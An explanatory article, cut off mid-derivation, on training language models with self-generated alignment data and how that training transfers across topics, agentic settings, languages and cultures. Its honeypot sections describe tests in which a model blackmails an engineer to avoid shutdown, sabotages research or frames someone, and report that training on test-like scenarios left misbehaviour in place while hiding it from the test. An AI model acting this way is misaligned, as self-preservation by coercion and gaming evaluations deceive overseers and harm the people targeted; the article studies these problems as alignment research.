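# How well alignment training on a model's own generated data transfers to new topics and cultures

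## What self-generated alignment data is and what transfer means

Developers first pretrain a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, by adjusting its internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of web pages, books and code. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, good or bad. Alignment training is further training meant to make the model behave as its developers and users want, which includes being honest and helpful and refusing to assist with crimes.

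People used to write most of the examples and judgments for alignment training. Language models now write a growing share of them, and sometimes a model trains on data it wrote itself. Even a very large dataset covers only a small part of what users will ask about. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers cannot demonstrate every behaviour they want in every environment. The training therefore has to carry over to cases outside the data.

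### Four ways to train

Suppose a user asks how to secretly read a partner's messages. The developer wants the model to decline to help with the spying and to offer help with the worry behind it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on a question paired with a good answer and raises the probability of each token in that answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs two answers, say the good one and one that explains how to install spyware. Training raises the probability of the first relative to the second. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method as a way of learning from preferences without reinforcement learning. For a question $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, training minimises

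$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the copy.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes new answers to a question instead of being given one. A scorer rates the answers, and training reinforces the ones that score high. Traditionally, the scorer is a reward model, a separate model trained to imitate human preferences. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model.

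Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains the model on generated articles and stories rather than conversations. An example is a column about why a decent AI assistant won't help people spy on their partners. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a report from the AI company Anthropic on its Claude models, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue that documents leave room for long discussions of values that would be awkward in a chat. Alignment midtraining, which Baines and colleagues study in their experiments, applies the same idea with a large volume of documents, generally before SFT and RL.

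### Who writes which part

An alignment dataset can contain prompts (the users' side of the conversation), answers, labels (judgments of which answer is better, or whether an answer is safe) and documents. Each part can come from the model itself, an earlier or related model, a stronger model, or people. Here, data is self-generated if the model being trained, or a frozen copy of it, wrote the answers, and teacher-generated if a different model, usually a stronger one, wrote them.

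The literature uses the word "self" more loosely. In the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), Yang, Xerri and colleagues count a system as self-improving even when it relies on outside teachers, critics or reward models, as long as the loop runs without people. A paper with "self" in its title may therefore describe a method that depends on other models, so each component has to be checked.

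In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), an SDF experiment, none of the training documents came from the model being trained. Two Claude models planned and wrote about 56,000 documents to train Llama 3.3 70B, a model from another company. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes a mixed case in which the student model writes the text and a teacher model supplies the probabilities the student should have assigned at each token. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) took prompts from SafeChain, an existing safety dataset, and had a frozen copy of the model write all the answers. For harmful prompts, they added an instruction before the prompt telling the copy to refuse, and a separate safety classifier removed unsafe answers. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also uses SafeChain prompts, but the model writes new answers throughout training,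 and a version of it that sees an extra instruction supplies corrections.

Kutasov and colleagues went furthest in using a model to generate the data. Their "difficult advice" data consists of conversations in which users ask for help with ethical dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the prompts and answers and then rewrote the answers, guided by Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave).

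| Study | Model in training | Prompts | Answers or documents | Labels or corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shallow Beliefs* | Llama 3.3 70B | none | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (ideas), Claude Haiku 4.5 (text) | none |
| *Can Native Safety Travel?* | SmolLM2-1.7B | outside the model | the model itself | SafeLM-1.7B, token by token |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | existing dataset | frozen copy of the model | Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier |
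| *Reducing the Safety Tax* | reasoning models | existing dataset | the model itself, afresh during training | the model with an extra instruction |
| Kutasov and colleagues, advice data | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4, guided by the constitution |

Even the last row is not free of outside help, since the constitution and the instructions for the pipeline came from Anthropic.

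### Why developers use it

The obvious reason to train on self-generated data is cost. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024) note in *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* that human annotation can be prohibitively expensive at scale. A model can produce examples in any quantity and to specification, for instance with more of them in languages that have little text. Yang and colleagues also worry that once a model matches its human supervisors in some domain, it may no longer learn much from their feedback.

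Both reasons apply equally to data from a stronger teacher. The specific case for self-generation is closeness to what the model already writes. A model that trains on someone else's answers has to absorb the other author's phrasing and reasoning habits along with the lesson, and it may lose abilities on the way. Lee and colleagues make this precise with KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over answers to some prompt, and let a filter accept a share $\alpha$ of them. For any target distribution $r$ that contains only accepted answers,

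$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+})$$

where $p^{+}$ is the model's own output with the rejected answers removed. The first term is the price of filtering, and every target pays it. The second is zero only if the target is exactly $p^{+}$. A teacher's answers therefore sit further away unless the teacher happens to write just like the student. (The refusal instruction also shifts the answers away from $p^{+}$, so on harmful prompts the advantage of self-generation is conditional.)

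A small divergence doesn't guarantee a good model, but it usually goes with better results. The original SafeChain answers came from a 70-billion-parameter teacher. When Qwen3-0.6B trained on them, its average on four reasoning tests fell from 44.95% to 39.86%. When it trained on its own answers to the same prompts, the average fell only to 43.97%. Its average failure rate on safety tests fell from 48.22% to 29.65% with its own answers, but only to 45.27% with the teacher's. For the 4-billion-parameter version, training on the teacher's answers barely reduced reasoning ability but made the safety average worse.

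*RL's Razor* (2025) and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attribute the milder forgetting under RL to training on answers the model generates during training. Who writes the text seems to matter even when the teacher stays the same. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, training on teacher-written text could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety training did.

### Four directions of transfer

Training transfers when it improves behaviour on cases that the data did not contain. Researchers check this with out-of-distribution tests, which differ from the training data in some stated way. For the model that learned not to help users read a partner's messages, a test could differ in any of four ways.

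- New topic: an employer wants to read the private mail of the staff.
- New setting: the model no longer gives advice in a chat but acts with tools. It is sorting a company's email and comes across a secret that it could exploit.
- New language: the original question arrives in Swahili.
- New culture: the standard for a good answer shifts, because people elsewhere draw the line between privacy and family duty differently.

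A model can learn its training examples well and still do poorly on cases they don't cover. Baines and colleagues invented a charter of seven rules and trained models on generated documents about all seven, then on examples that demonstrated only five. The models followed those five almost perfectly. On the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. This is real transfer, but too weak for a developer to rely on.

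Safety may also transfer less readily than skill. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to imitate either a careful teacher or a careless one, using data the teachers generated. One agent was a Llama 3.2 model working in customer-management software. Agents copied both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they had much more trouble copying the careful one. The researchers suggest that the right action changes more sharply from task to task when it must also be safe, and they proved this for many cases of a simple control problem. If this holds for language models in general, more examples of the same tasks won't close the gap.

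### Honeypots, and tests that resemble the training data

Honeypot evaluations are a common way to test whether alignment training transfers from chat to action. They put the model in a fictional scenario where it could misbehave and record whether it does. In the best-known one, the model handles a company's email, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. The score is the share of runs in which the model resorts to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues combine this scenario with others about sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

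The quickest way to improve a model's score on a honeypot test is to train it on similar scenarios. Anthropic tried this with scenarios generated by Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model whose training included such scenarios, had a blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations far from the training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. This kind of training leaves much of the misbehavior in place but makes the test less able to detect it. Developers can also train on test-like data by accident. Liu and colleagues warn that generated data may contain reworded test questions, which checks for matching strings of tokens will miss. A low honeypot score is therefore informative only if we know how different the training data was from the test.

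### Why language and culture are separate axes

A test in Arabic is not necessarily a test of Arab culture, because people who share a language can differ in culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a question in Spanish, which may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, whose health beliefs and resources differ a good deal. Language is still the usual stand-in for culture because every prompt has a language and few prompts mention a country.

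The language of a question changes a model's answer, but doesn't necessarily make it fit the user's culture better. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that models give culturally different advice when asked the same question in different languages. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) separates the effect of the user's language from that of a stated country. It finds that the local language shifted Claude towards collectivist values and Gemini towards personal autonomy, so they can hardly both be adapting correctly. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a comparison across seven countries, models showed cultural sensitivity in 47.48% of cases with local-language prompts and 47.54% with English ones.

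Fluency in a language doesn't guarantee agreement with local values either. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, found that better language skills went along with closer agreement with local values in Google's Gemma models but not in OpenAI's. Those models are now old, but newer evidence is no more reassuring. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) provide perhaps the cleanest comparison in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. Algerians and Saudis gave different answers to the same Arabic questionnaire. None of four recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, reproduced the difference, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic.

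### How researchers measure culture

Cultural tests measure different things. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 375 papers, distinguishes nine cultural capabilities, from translation to avoiding harm. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts tests by whether they treat culture as knowledge, preferences, behaviour in context, or stereotypes to avoid. Three kinds of test matter most for alignment data.

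Value surveys compare a model's opinions with those of a population, typically taken from the World Values Survey, a large international poll, and summarize the match as a cultural alignment score. Models often give neutral or cautious replies to blunt survey questions, so *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) turns the questions into dilemmas in which the model has to choose. Some studies also separate language from country by testing several countries in the same language. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) covers Egypt, Jordan and Morocco in Arabic, and Argentina, Colombia and Mexico in Spanish.

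Tests of everyday knowledge have right and wrong answers. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two common ones: BLEnD, with questions about daily life in 16 cultures, and CulturalBench, which covers 45 countries.

Tests of social norms concern what people find acceptable. NormAd covers etiquette in 75 countries. Eriksson and colleagues used ratings from more than 25,000 people in 90 societies, who judged 15 ordinary behaviours, such as talking or flirting, in ten situations each. The models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half on average, and their estimates correlated only weakly (0.23 to 0.33) with the actual differences.

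A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence of good results on the others, since a model can correctly answer what people eat at a festival and still be wrong about what would offend them. Most of these tests also treat a country as one culture, which AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise.

### Can a model teach itself something new?

Training on self-generated data does little harm to a model's abilities because the data is close to what the model already writes. For the same reason, it is unclear whether this training can teach the model anything it does not already do by default.

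Lee and colleagues think it can, within limits. They hypothesise that a model that complies with a harmful request often still has the knowledge to recognise the harm. An instruction gets the model to use that knowledge, and training makes it do so without the instruction. This is plausible for refusing dangerous requests, and the Qwen3 results fit it.

Researchers dispute whether models already have the cultural knowledge that training is meant to elicit. Many methods assume they do, but Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) call this assumption incomplete in *The Culture Funnel* because cultural content is scarce in the data of the later training stages. Eriksson and colleagues could not tell from their results whether the models lacked the knowledge or the prompts had failed to elicit it. The answer determines what self-generation can do. In the formula above, $\alpha$ is the share of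 the model's answers that the filter accepts. If the model never produces a good answer to some kind of question, even with help from an instruction, $\alpha$ is zero and there is nothing to train on. If the filter has the same blind spot as the model, the outcome is worse because the filter accepts wrong answers and the model trains on them.

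## How a model writes its own alignment data

A pipeline for self-generated alignment data can have five steps: choosing topics, writing prompts, drafting answers, revising the drafts and labelling the results. Few pipelines use all five. Most later work follows the pattern of two papers from December 2022. *Self-Instruct* had a model write prompts and answers, and *Constitutional AI* had a model revise and label answers.

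### Growing prompts from a few seeds

A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so developers can't just ask it for training data. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) instead gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a list of examples to continue. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and a worked example. Each prompt contained eight instructions, six from the human seeds and two from GPT-3's earlier output, and GPT-3 added new ones to the list.

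GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each instruction. For classification tasks, it wrote the answer first and then an input to match, because inputs written first tended to favour one answer. For a task about detecting grammar errors, for example, it usually wrote grammatical sentences. Simple rules removed malformed examples and near-duplicates, and the remaining instructions went into the pool. The process ended with 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples.

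Wang and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on this data. On 119 tasks outside the training data, its word overlap with reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9 points. An OpenAI model trained on human annotations and private user data scored 40.8. Much of the gain probably came from learning what an answer looks like, since the original GPT-3 tended to write irrelevant text and run on past the answer.

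One of the researchers checked 200 of the generated examples and found only 54% valid in every part. GPT-3 did 10% better in human ratings after training on answers that a stronger OpenAI model had rewritten for the same prompts. With SafeChain, Lee and colleagues found instead that the model's own answers worked better than a teacher's. The results probably differ because GPT-3 often couldn't write a good answer.

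Other projects let a stronger model write the data from the start. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) says that chatbots such as Alpaca got their conversational ability from models people had already aligned. The paper's own model, Dromedary, instead relied on 16 written principles and very little human annotation. *REFINE-AF* (2025) had Llama 2 and Mistral models generate instructions from the same 175 seeds as Self-Instruct, and added reinforcement learning with automated feedback. Generating 15,000 instructions took about 20 days.

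### Critique, revision and labels

*Self-Instruct* accepted or rejected drafts but never improved them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had the model rewrite its drafts, aiming to make the model harmless without human labels for harm. They started from an assistant that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so it would help with almost anything. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app.

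The researchers then told the assistant to point out what was harmful or illegal in its answer, and it wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. When told to rewrite the answer, it advised against the plan. The researchers kept only the user's question and the revised answer. For each prompt, they ran the critique and revision four times in a row, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a pretrained model wrote another 140,335 from examples.

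The revisions then served as SFT data for a pretrained model, together with ordinary helpful answers. The data in this stage therefore came from a closely related model, the assistant that had written the revisions, rather than from the model being trained.

In the next stage, the newly trained model itself wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model, usually a pretrained one, was given both answers and one of 16 principles, and chose the less harmful answer. Its probabilities for "A" and "B" became the label, so a 70% probability for A gave a label of 0.7 instead of 1. When the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, it gave one answer a probability of almost 100% every time, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without this limit, the trained model gave more extreme answers. The researchers then trained a preference model on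 these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and used it to provide the reward for RL.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to mark down evasive answers, while the older human labels came from a period when such answers were rewarded. With too much RL, the model attached stock phrases to its refusals, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

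Writing critiques helped small models, but large models did about as well when they revised their responses without critiquing them first. Many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions that followed were usually still improvements. Apparently a large model could apply a principle without first correctly identifying what was wrong with the response.

Anthropic has trained Claude with versions of this method since 2023 but no longer uses a list of principles. The constitution it published in January 2026 explains why Anthropic wants certain behaviour and keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes cases. Claude uses the document to write conversations, answers and rankings of answers that can be used to train later versions, so the data comes from a predecessor of the model being trained.

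### Answering with a hidden instruction

Another technique tries to get a better first draft instead of revising a bad one. The developer puts a guiding instruction in front of the prompt, lets the model answer, and then trains the model on the prompt and answer without the instruction. Afterwards the model should behave as if the instruction were still there.

Let $c$ be the hidden instruction, with the other symbols as in the DPO formula. If the developer keeps all the answers, training minimises

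$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid c,x)}\left[-\log \pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

The frozen copy generates $y$ given the instruction $c$, and the model is trained on $y$ without $c$. Up to a constant, the expression is the KL divergence between the frozen copy's output distribution with the instruction and the trained model's distribution without it.

The technique goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which called it context distillation. The prompt consisted of fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. None of them showed the assistant refusing to help with something harmful, but the prompt also improved scores on tests about harm. On many of the tests, but not all, a model trained this way did about as well without the conversations as a model that still had them in its prompt.

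Researchers now often call the technique self-distillation, because the same model is both teacher and student. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) explains that the teacher has extra information rather than greater ability. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In the off-policy form, which the formula describes, the copy with the instruction writes the text. In the on-policy form, the copy without the instruction writes the text, and the copy with it supplies the target probabilities for each token. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses the on-policy form to move knowledge from a prompt into the model's weights. This form is appealing because it corrects the model on text it would actually produce, including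 its mistakes.

The most prominent safety application is OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the method behind the company's o-series of reasoning models. These models write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI objected that in Constitutional AI the principles only helped to make the labels, so the trained model never learned the principles themselves. Its own recipe has four steps:

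1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. For each safety prompt, put the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety rules in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Let the model reason and answer, then delete the rules.
3. Filter the results with a reward model that can see the rules, and run SFT on the rest.
4. Run RL with the same reward model.

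People wrote the rules, and the model wrote the reasoning and the answers. Because the reasoning refers to the rules, the model learns their content along with the behaviour. In one example, a user sends an encoded message asking for an untraceable way to pay for a pornographic website. The o1 model decodes the request, refers to the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses, even though the policy is not in the prompt.

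OpenAI reported that o1 did far better than GPT-4o on a range of safety tests. The comparison doesn't isolate the recipe's effect, because o1, unlike GPT-4o, also reasons before it answers. Later versions of the recipe often don't use self-generated data. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), as in several earlier studies, stronger reasoning models write the data for weaker ones. The paper finds that larger teacher models write fewer harmful answers.

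Most other uses of the technique try to keep the answer from mentioning the hidden text, because a phrase like "the guidelines above" makes no sense once the guidelines are removed. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) applies the technique to labelling. A cheaper grading model reads an expert grader's feedback and writes its own assessment, and a filter discards assessments that mention the feedback. Training the cheaper model on the remaining assessments worked as well as training it on the same amount of the expert's own grading.

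Kutasov and colleagues tested how much it helps to add an instruction to the system prompt while generating training data, then remove it before training. They call this instruction a system prompt injection. Claude first generated thousands of scenarios resembling their honeypot evaluations, and a filter kept only the transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these reduced Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers using injections. The best injection was an instruction to think carefully about the role of AI, work openly within society's rules and leave final decisions to humans. Training on the answers generated with it reduced the rate to about 3%.

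The answers were well behaved in both datasets, but with the injection the model more often reasoned about its ethical obligations and less often passed up the chance to misbehave without mentioning it. The injection's author also partly wrote the answers, because some of the injection's wording remained in them after the injection was deleted. The injection described the model as "deeply opposed to deception", and in a published excerpt the model calls itself "explicitly opposed to deception".

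The researchers also tried the reverse approach, placing very well-behaved training answers after a system prompt that told the model to stop at nothing to reach its goals. That prompt normally makes misbehaviour more common, but training the model to behave well in spite of it reduced misbehaviour by more.

The content of the hidden text can matter a good deal. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a model to solve problems and varied what its teacher copy could see. The model scored 5.27 points higher when the teacher saw a step-by-step critique of the model's own attempt, written by a frozen critic model, than when it saw a reference solution. A reference solution differs from the model's attempt in wording and approach throughout, so it pushes the model to change even the steps it got right. The study didn't deal with values, but a reference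 answer to a moral dilemma could plausibly have the same drawback. The refusal instruction in *ThinkSafe*, by contrast, gives the model a stance to take but no text to imitate.

### The six steps of the difficult advice pipeline

The "difficult advice" data combines a hidden instruction with revision. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote it for its own training. Kutasov and colleagues preferred it to the larger Claude Opus 4, which was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. The pipeline runs as follows:

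1. Break the constitution into smaller sections that separate prompts can address.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem and the stakes are fairly high, such as settling a copyright dispute about AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it, with guidance from the researchers.
5. Generate a first answer with a hidden instruction that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
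6. Show Claude the whole conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to fit that section as well as possible.

Claude generated the topics through a branching process. It first read the constitution and a short summary of the behaviour that worried the researchers, which was a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. From these it derived a list of principles, then several types of prompt for each principle, then a scenario for each type. Anthropic uses a similar tree for its training documents, with a hundred document types branching into several thousand subtypes. Claude still tends to repeat itself, so the instructions for the documents ban overused names, including Chen, Sarah and Emily.

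In the difficult advice data, the user is always the one facing the dilemma, so the conversations look nothing like the honeypot tests. But the researchers used the summary to aim the conversations at the fault those tests measure. Good honeypot scores therefore show that the training carried over to a new setting, and give less evidence about faults that nobody thought to put in a summary.

Anthropic published one conversation, chosen at random. In it, a security architect for a power grid explains that staff must approve any defensive measure affecting more than 10% of the network, but attacks now move faster than the approvals. The architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to name a number and says the decision belongs to the operations teams, the company's leadership and perhaps regulators. It then suggests ways to speed up approvals and proposes different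 limits for measures with different levels of risk. The answer gives useful advice and demonstrates respect for human oversight in a case where oversight slows the defense against attacks.

The researchers retrained the model without some of the steps to find out which ones mattered. The misbehaviour rates are averages over the three honeypot scenarios.

| Training data | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
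| None (Claude Sonnet 4 as it was) | 22% |
| Full pipeline | about 1% |
| Without step 4, the rewriting of prompts | 2% |
| Without step 6, the final rewriting of answers | 19% |

The difference between 1% and 2% is within the margin of error, so the work on the prompts had no clear effect on this test. Without the final rewriting, the data was almost useless, even though the model was given a hidden instruction when it wrote the answers. The instruction worked much better in the honeypot-like scenarios, perhaps because that dataset was larger and already resembled the test.

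Together with the results of Bai and colleagues, this suggests that much of the value comes from revising against a written standard. It seems easier for a model to improve an answer when given the relevant principle than to write the improved answer straight away. The gap may be closing. Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could write and review a prompt, and perhaps an answer too, in one step.

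### One model in every role

In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to minimize input from people and other models. In their method, Self-Alignment Optimization, one model writes the prompts and the answers and ranks the answers.

The model receives a short description of a person, such as a political analyst who specialises in El Salvador, and writes one prompt that person might ask. It then writes two answers to the prompt and ranks them by relevance, accuracy, completeness and clarity. The default dataset has 60,000 of these ranked pairs of answers.

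Training uses SimPO, a variant of DPO. With the notation of the DPO formula, and $|y|$ for the length of an answer in tokens, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Dividing by length stops long answers from counting for more just because they have more tokens. The constant $\gamma$ sets a minimum margin between the two answers. Unlike DPO's formula, this one contains no frozen copy of the model, so no term keeps the model near its starting point.

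The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Google's Gemma-2-9B-it won 38.1% of comparisons before training and 66.0% after. When corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers, its win rate rose from 51.1% to 69.2%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's corrected win rate rose from 22.9% to 33.3%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, Gemma improved from 40.8% to 54.3%.

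Average scores on six tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning hardly changed (74.28 to 74.41 for Gemma). When Gemma trained with the same algorithm on UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset, it did equally well on AlpacaEval, but its average on those six tests fell to 70.38. These results fit the idea that training a model on its own text disturbs its abilities less than training it on text from other sources.

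Yin and colleagues also varied each part of the method, using 10,000 pairs. Without the personas, 45.7% of Gemma's prompts were repeats, including hundreds of requests to summarise *Pride and Prejudice*, and the win rate after training was 62.5% instead of 72.3%.

The choice of judge made an even larger difference. Gemma reached a win rate of 74% when it ranked the answers itself, 53% when GPT-4o ranked them, and 34% when Llama-3-8B did, which is below where it started. Yin and colleagues take this as evidence that Gemma is a surprisingly strong judge. That evidence is weaker after correcting for answer length, when Gemma's win rate is 70.3% with its own rankings, 63.4% with GPT-4o's, and 71.5% with those of the smaller GPT-4o mini. Gemma had partly learned to write longer answers, which AlpacaEval judges prefer. Training on its own rankings can also make a weak model worse. The win rate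 of the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 fell from 25.0% to 22.1%, perhaps because its rankings were too unreliable.

The larger problem for alignment is that none of the six benchmarks tests whether the model refuses dangerous requests, how it behaves with tools, or how it performs in other languages and cultures. They cover chat, mathematics and knowledge. One of them, TruthfulQA, measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and Gemma gained 2.6 points on it. The criteria for ranking answers also leave out harm. If a persona led to a dangerous request and neither answer refused it, the more complete set of instructions could be ranked higher. The results therefore show that a model can improve how other models rate its chat answers, which is much narrower than alignment.

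### What people still write

Even this method relies on more outside input than its title suggests. The personas come from Persona Hub, an outside collection built from web data, and the researchers wrote the four criteria. People have similar input into every other pipeline, and a small amount of human-written text can shape a very large dataset.

Principles have the widest reach. Bai and colleagues say they chose their 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way. They found that using more principles did not affect harmlessness scores but made the revisions more varied. They also recommended that a larger group of people rework the principles and adapt them to the place where a model will be used. Anthropic consulted outside experts on its 2026 constitution and asked earlier Claude models for comments, so the principles no longer come only from people.

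Seeds influence prompts in a similar way. Six of the eight examples shown to GPT-3 always came from the same few people at one American university. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025), which trained Llama-3-8B on data from its instruction-tuned version or from ChatGPT, scores the seeds. Mechanical tasks such as sorting numbers scored low, while tasks that called for some humanity, such as explaining how a stereotype can hurt someone, scored high.

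Cultural assumptions are least visible when they enter the data through the wording of instructions. For step 4 of the difficult advice pipeline, a researcher told Claude that its user messages didn't sound human enough. According to the guidance, people rarely begin with "Hi there" or give their name, and they write short, disorganised messages with little background. This may well describe the users the researcher had in mind, but in places where it is rude to ask a favour without a greeting and an introduction, the guidance would remove the messages that real people send.

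## How the data is filtered and which errors remain

Models write far more alignment data than people can check by hand, so developers use automatic filters to decide which examples to keep. A good filter removes a lot of bad data, but it can only select from the answers the model wrote, and it misses some kinds of errors.

### Five kinds of filter

Consider again the user who wants to read a partner's messages in secret, and suppose a model has written several answers.

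Filtering by rules takes the least work. Rules can remove answers that stop halfway, repeat an earlier example or contain a banned phrase, but they can't separate good advice from bad.

A safety classifier is a model that labels an exchange as safe or unsafe. It would reject instructions for installing spyware, but it would probably accept a curt refusal that ignores the user's worry, because the refusal isn't dangerous.

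Reward models score each answer, so a developer can keep the highest-scoring of several. But they learn errors from the preferences they are trained on, and Anthropic's preference model has failed as a filter.

In self-judging, a model grades its own answers, as Gemma did in the experiments of Yin and colleagues. This requires no second model, but the grading has the same knowledge gaps as the answers.

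Agreement filters have the model answer a question several times and keep the most common answer. This works well in mathematics, where correct solutions reach the same result and mistakes tend to produce different ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested a version for ordinary text. The model answered each prompt plainly, then with step-by-step reasoning, then as structured data, and the filter kept an example only if the plain answer agreed with one of the others. Some methods for cultural questions look for agreement across languages instead. All of these filters select for consistency, so they can keep a mistake that the model repeats.

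### What filtering does to a model's answers

The effect of a yes-or-no filter is easy to write down. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, let $\varphi(x,y)$ be 1 if the filter accepts answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and 0 if it doesn't. With $p(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the original model writes $y$, the share of answers that pass is

$$\alpha(x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\varphi(x,y)$$

and the answers that remain follow the distribution

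$$p^{+}(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,\varphi(x,y)}{\alpha(x)}$$

Filtering reduces the probability of rejected answers to zero and raises the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. If the filter accepts 40% of the answers, each accepted answer becomes 2.5 times as likely.

For accepted answers, $p=\alpha p^{+}$. The formula given earlier for the cost of filtering follows from this in one step, for any distribution $r$ over accepted answers:

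$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=\sum_y r(y\mid x)\log\frac{r(y\mid x)}{\alpha(x)\,p^{+}(y\mid x)}=-\log\alpha(x)+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^{+})$$

This gives Lee and colleagues' lemma that $p^{+}$ is closer to the original model, in KL divergence, than any other distribution over accepted answers. The divergence is $-\log\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of answers that pass the filter. With $\alpha=0.4$, that is $-\ln 0.4\approx 0.92$. It would be 0.01 if 99% of the answers passed, and 4.6 if 1% did.

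Filtering can also change the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most $1-\alpha$. On harmless prompts, the safety classifier in *ThinkSafe* rejected about 1% or less of the answers from the Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, so filtering could change the share of correct training answers on those prompts by at most about one percentage point. The trained model's accuracy could still differ from the original's, because training may not reproduce the filtered answers exactly. The lemma also only shows that the filtered answers stay close to the original model's, which is desirable only where the original model was right.

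### Steering the model towards acceptable answers

When few answers pass the filter, a developer has to generate many to get a usable dataset. Lee and colleagues avoid this with refusal steering, an instruction to refuse that also tells the model the prompt is harmful. This makes more answers pass, but it can change which acceptable answers the model writes.

To measure that change, let $q(y\mid x)$ be the model's distribution with the instruction, and let $w(y)=q(y\mid x)/p(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which the instruction changes an answer's probability. Averaged over $p^{+}$, this factor has a mean $m$, which equals the acceptance rate with the instruction divided by the rate without it. Let $V$ be the variance of $w$ over $p^{+}$, divided by $m^2$. Then the extra divergence from steering satisfies

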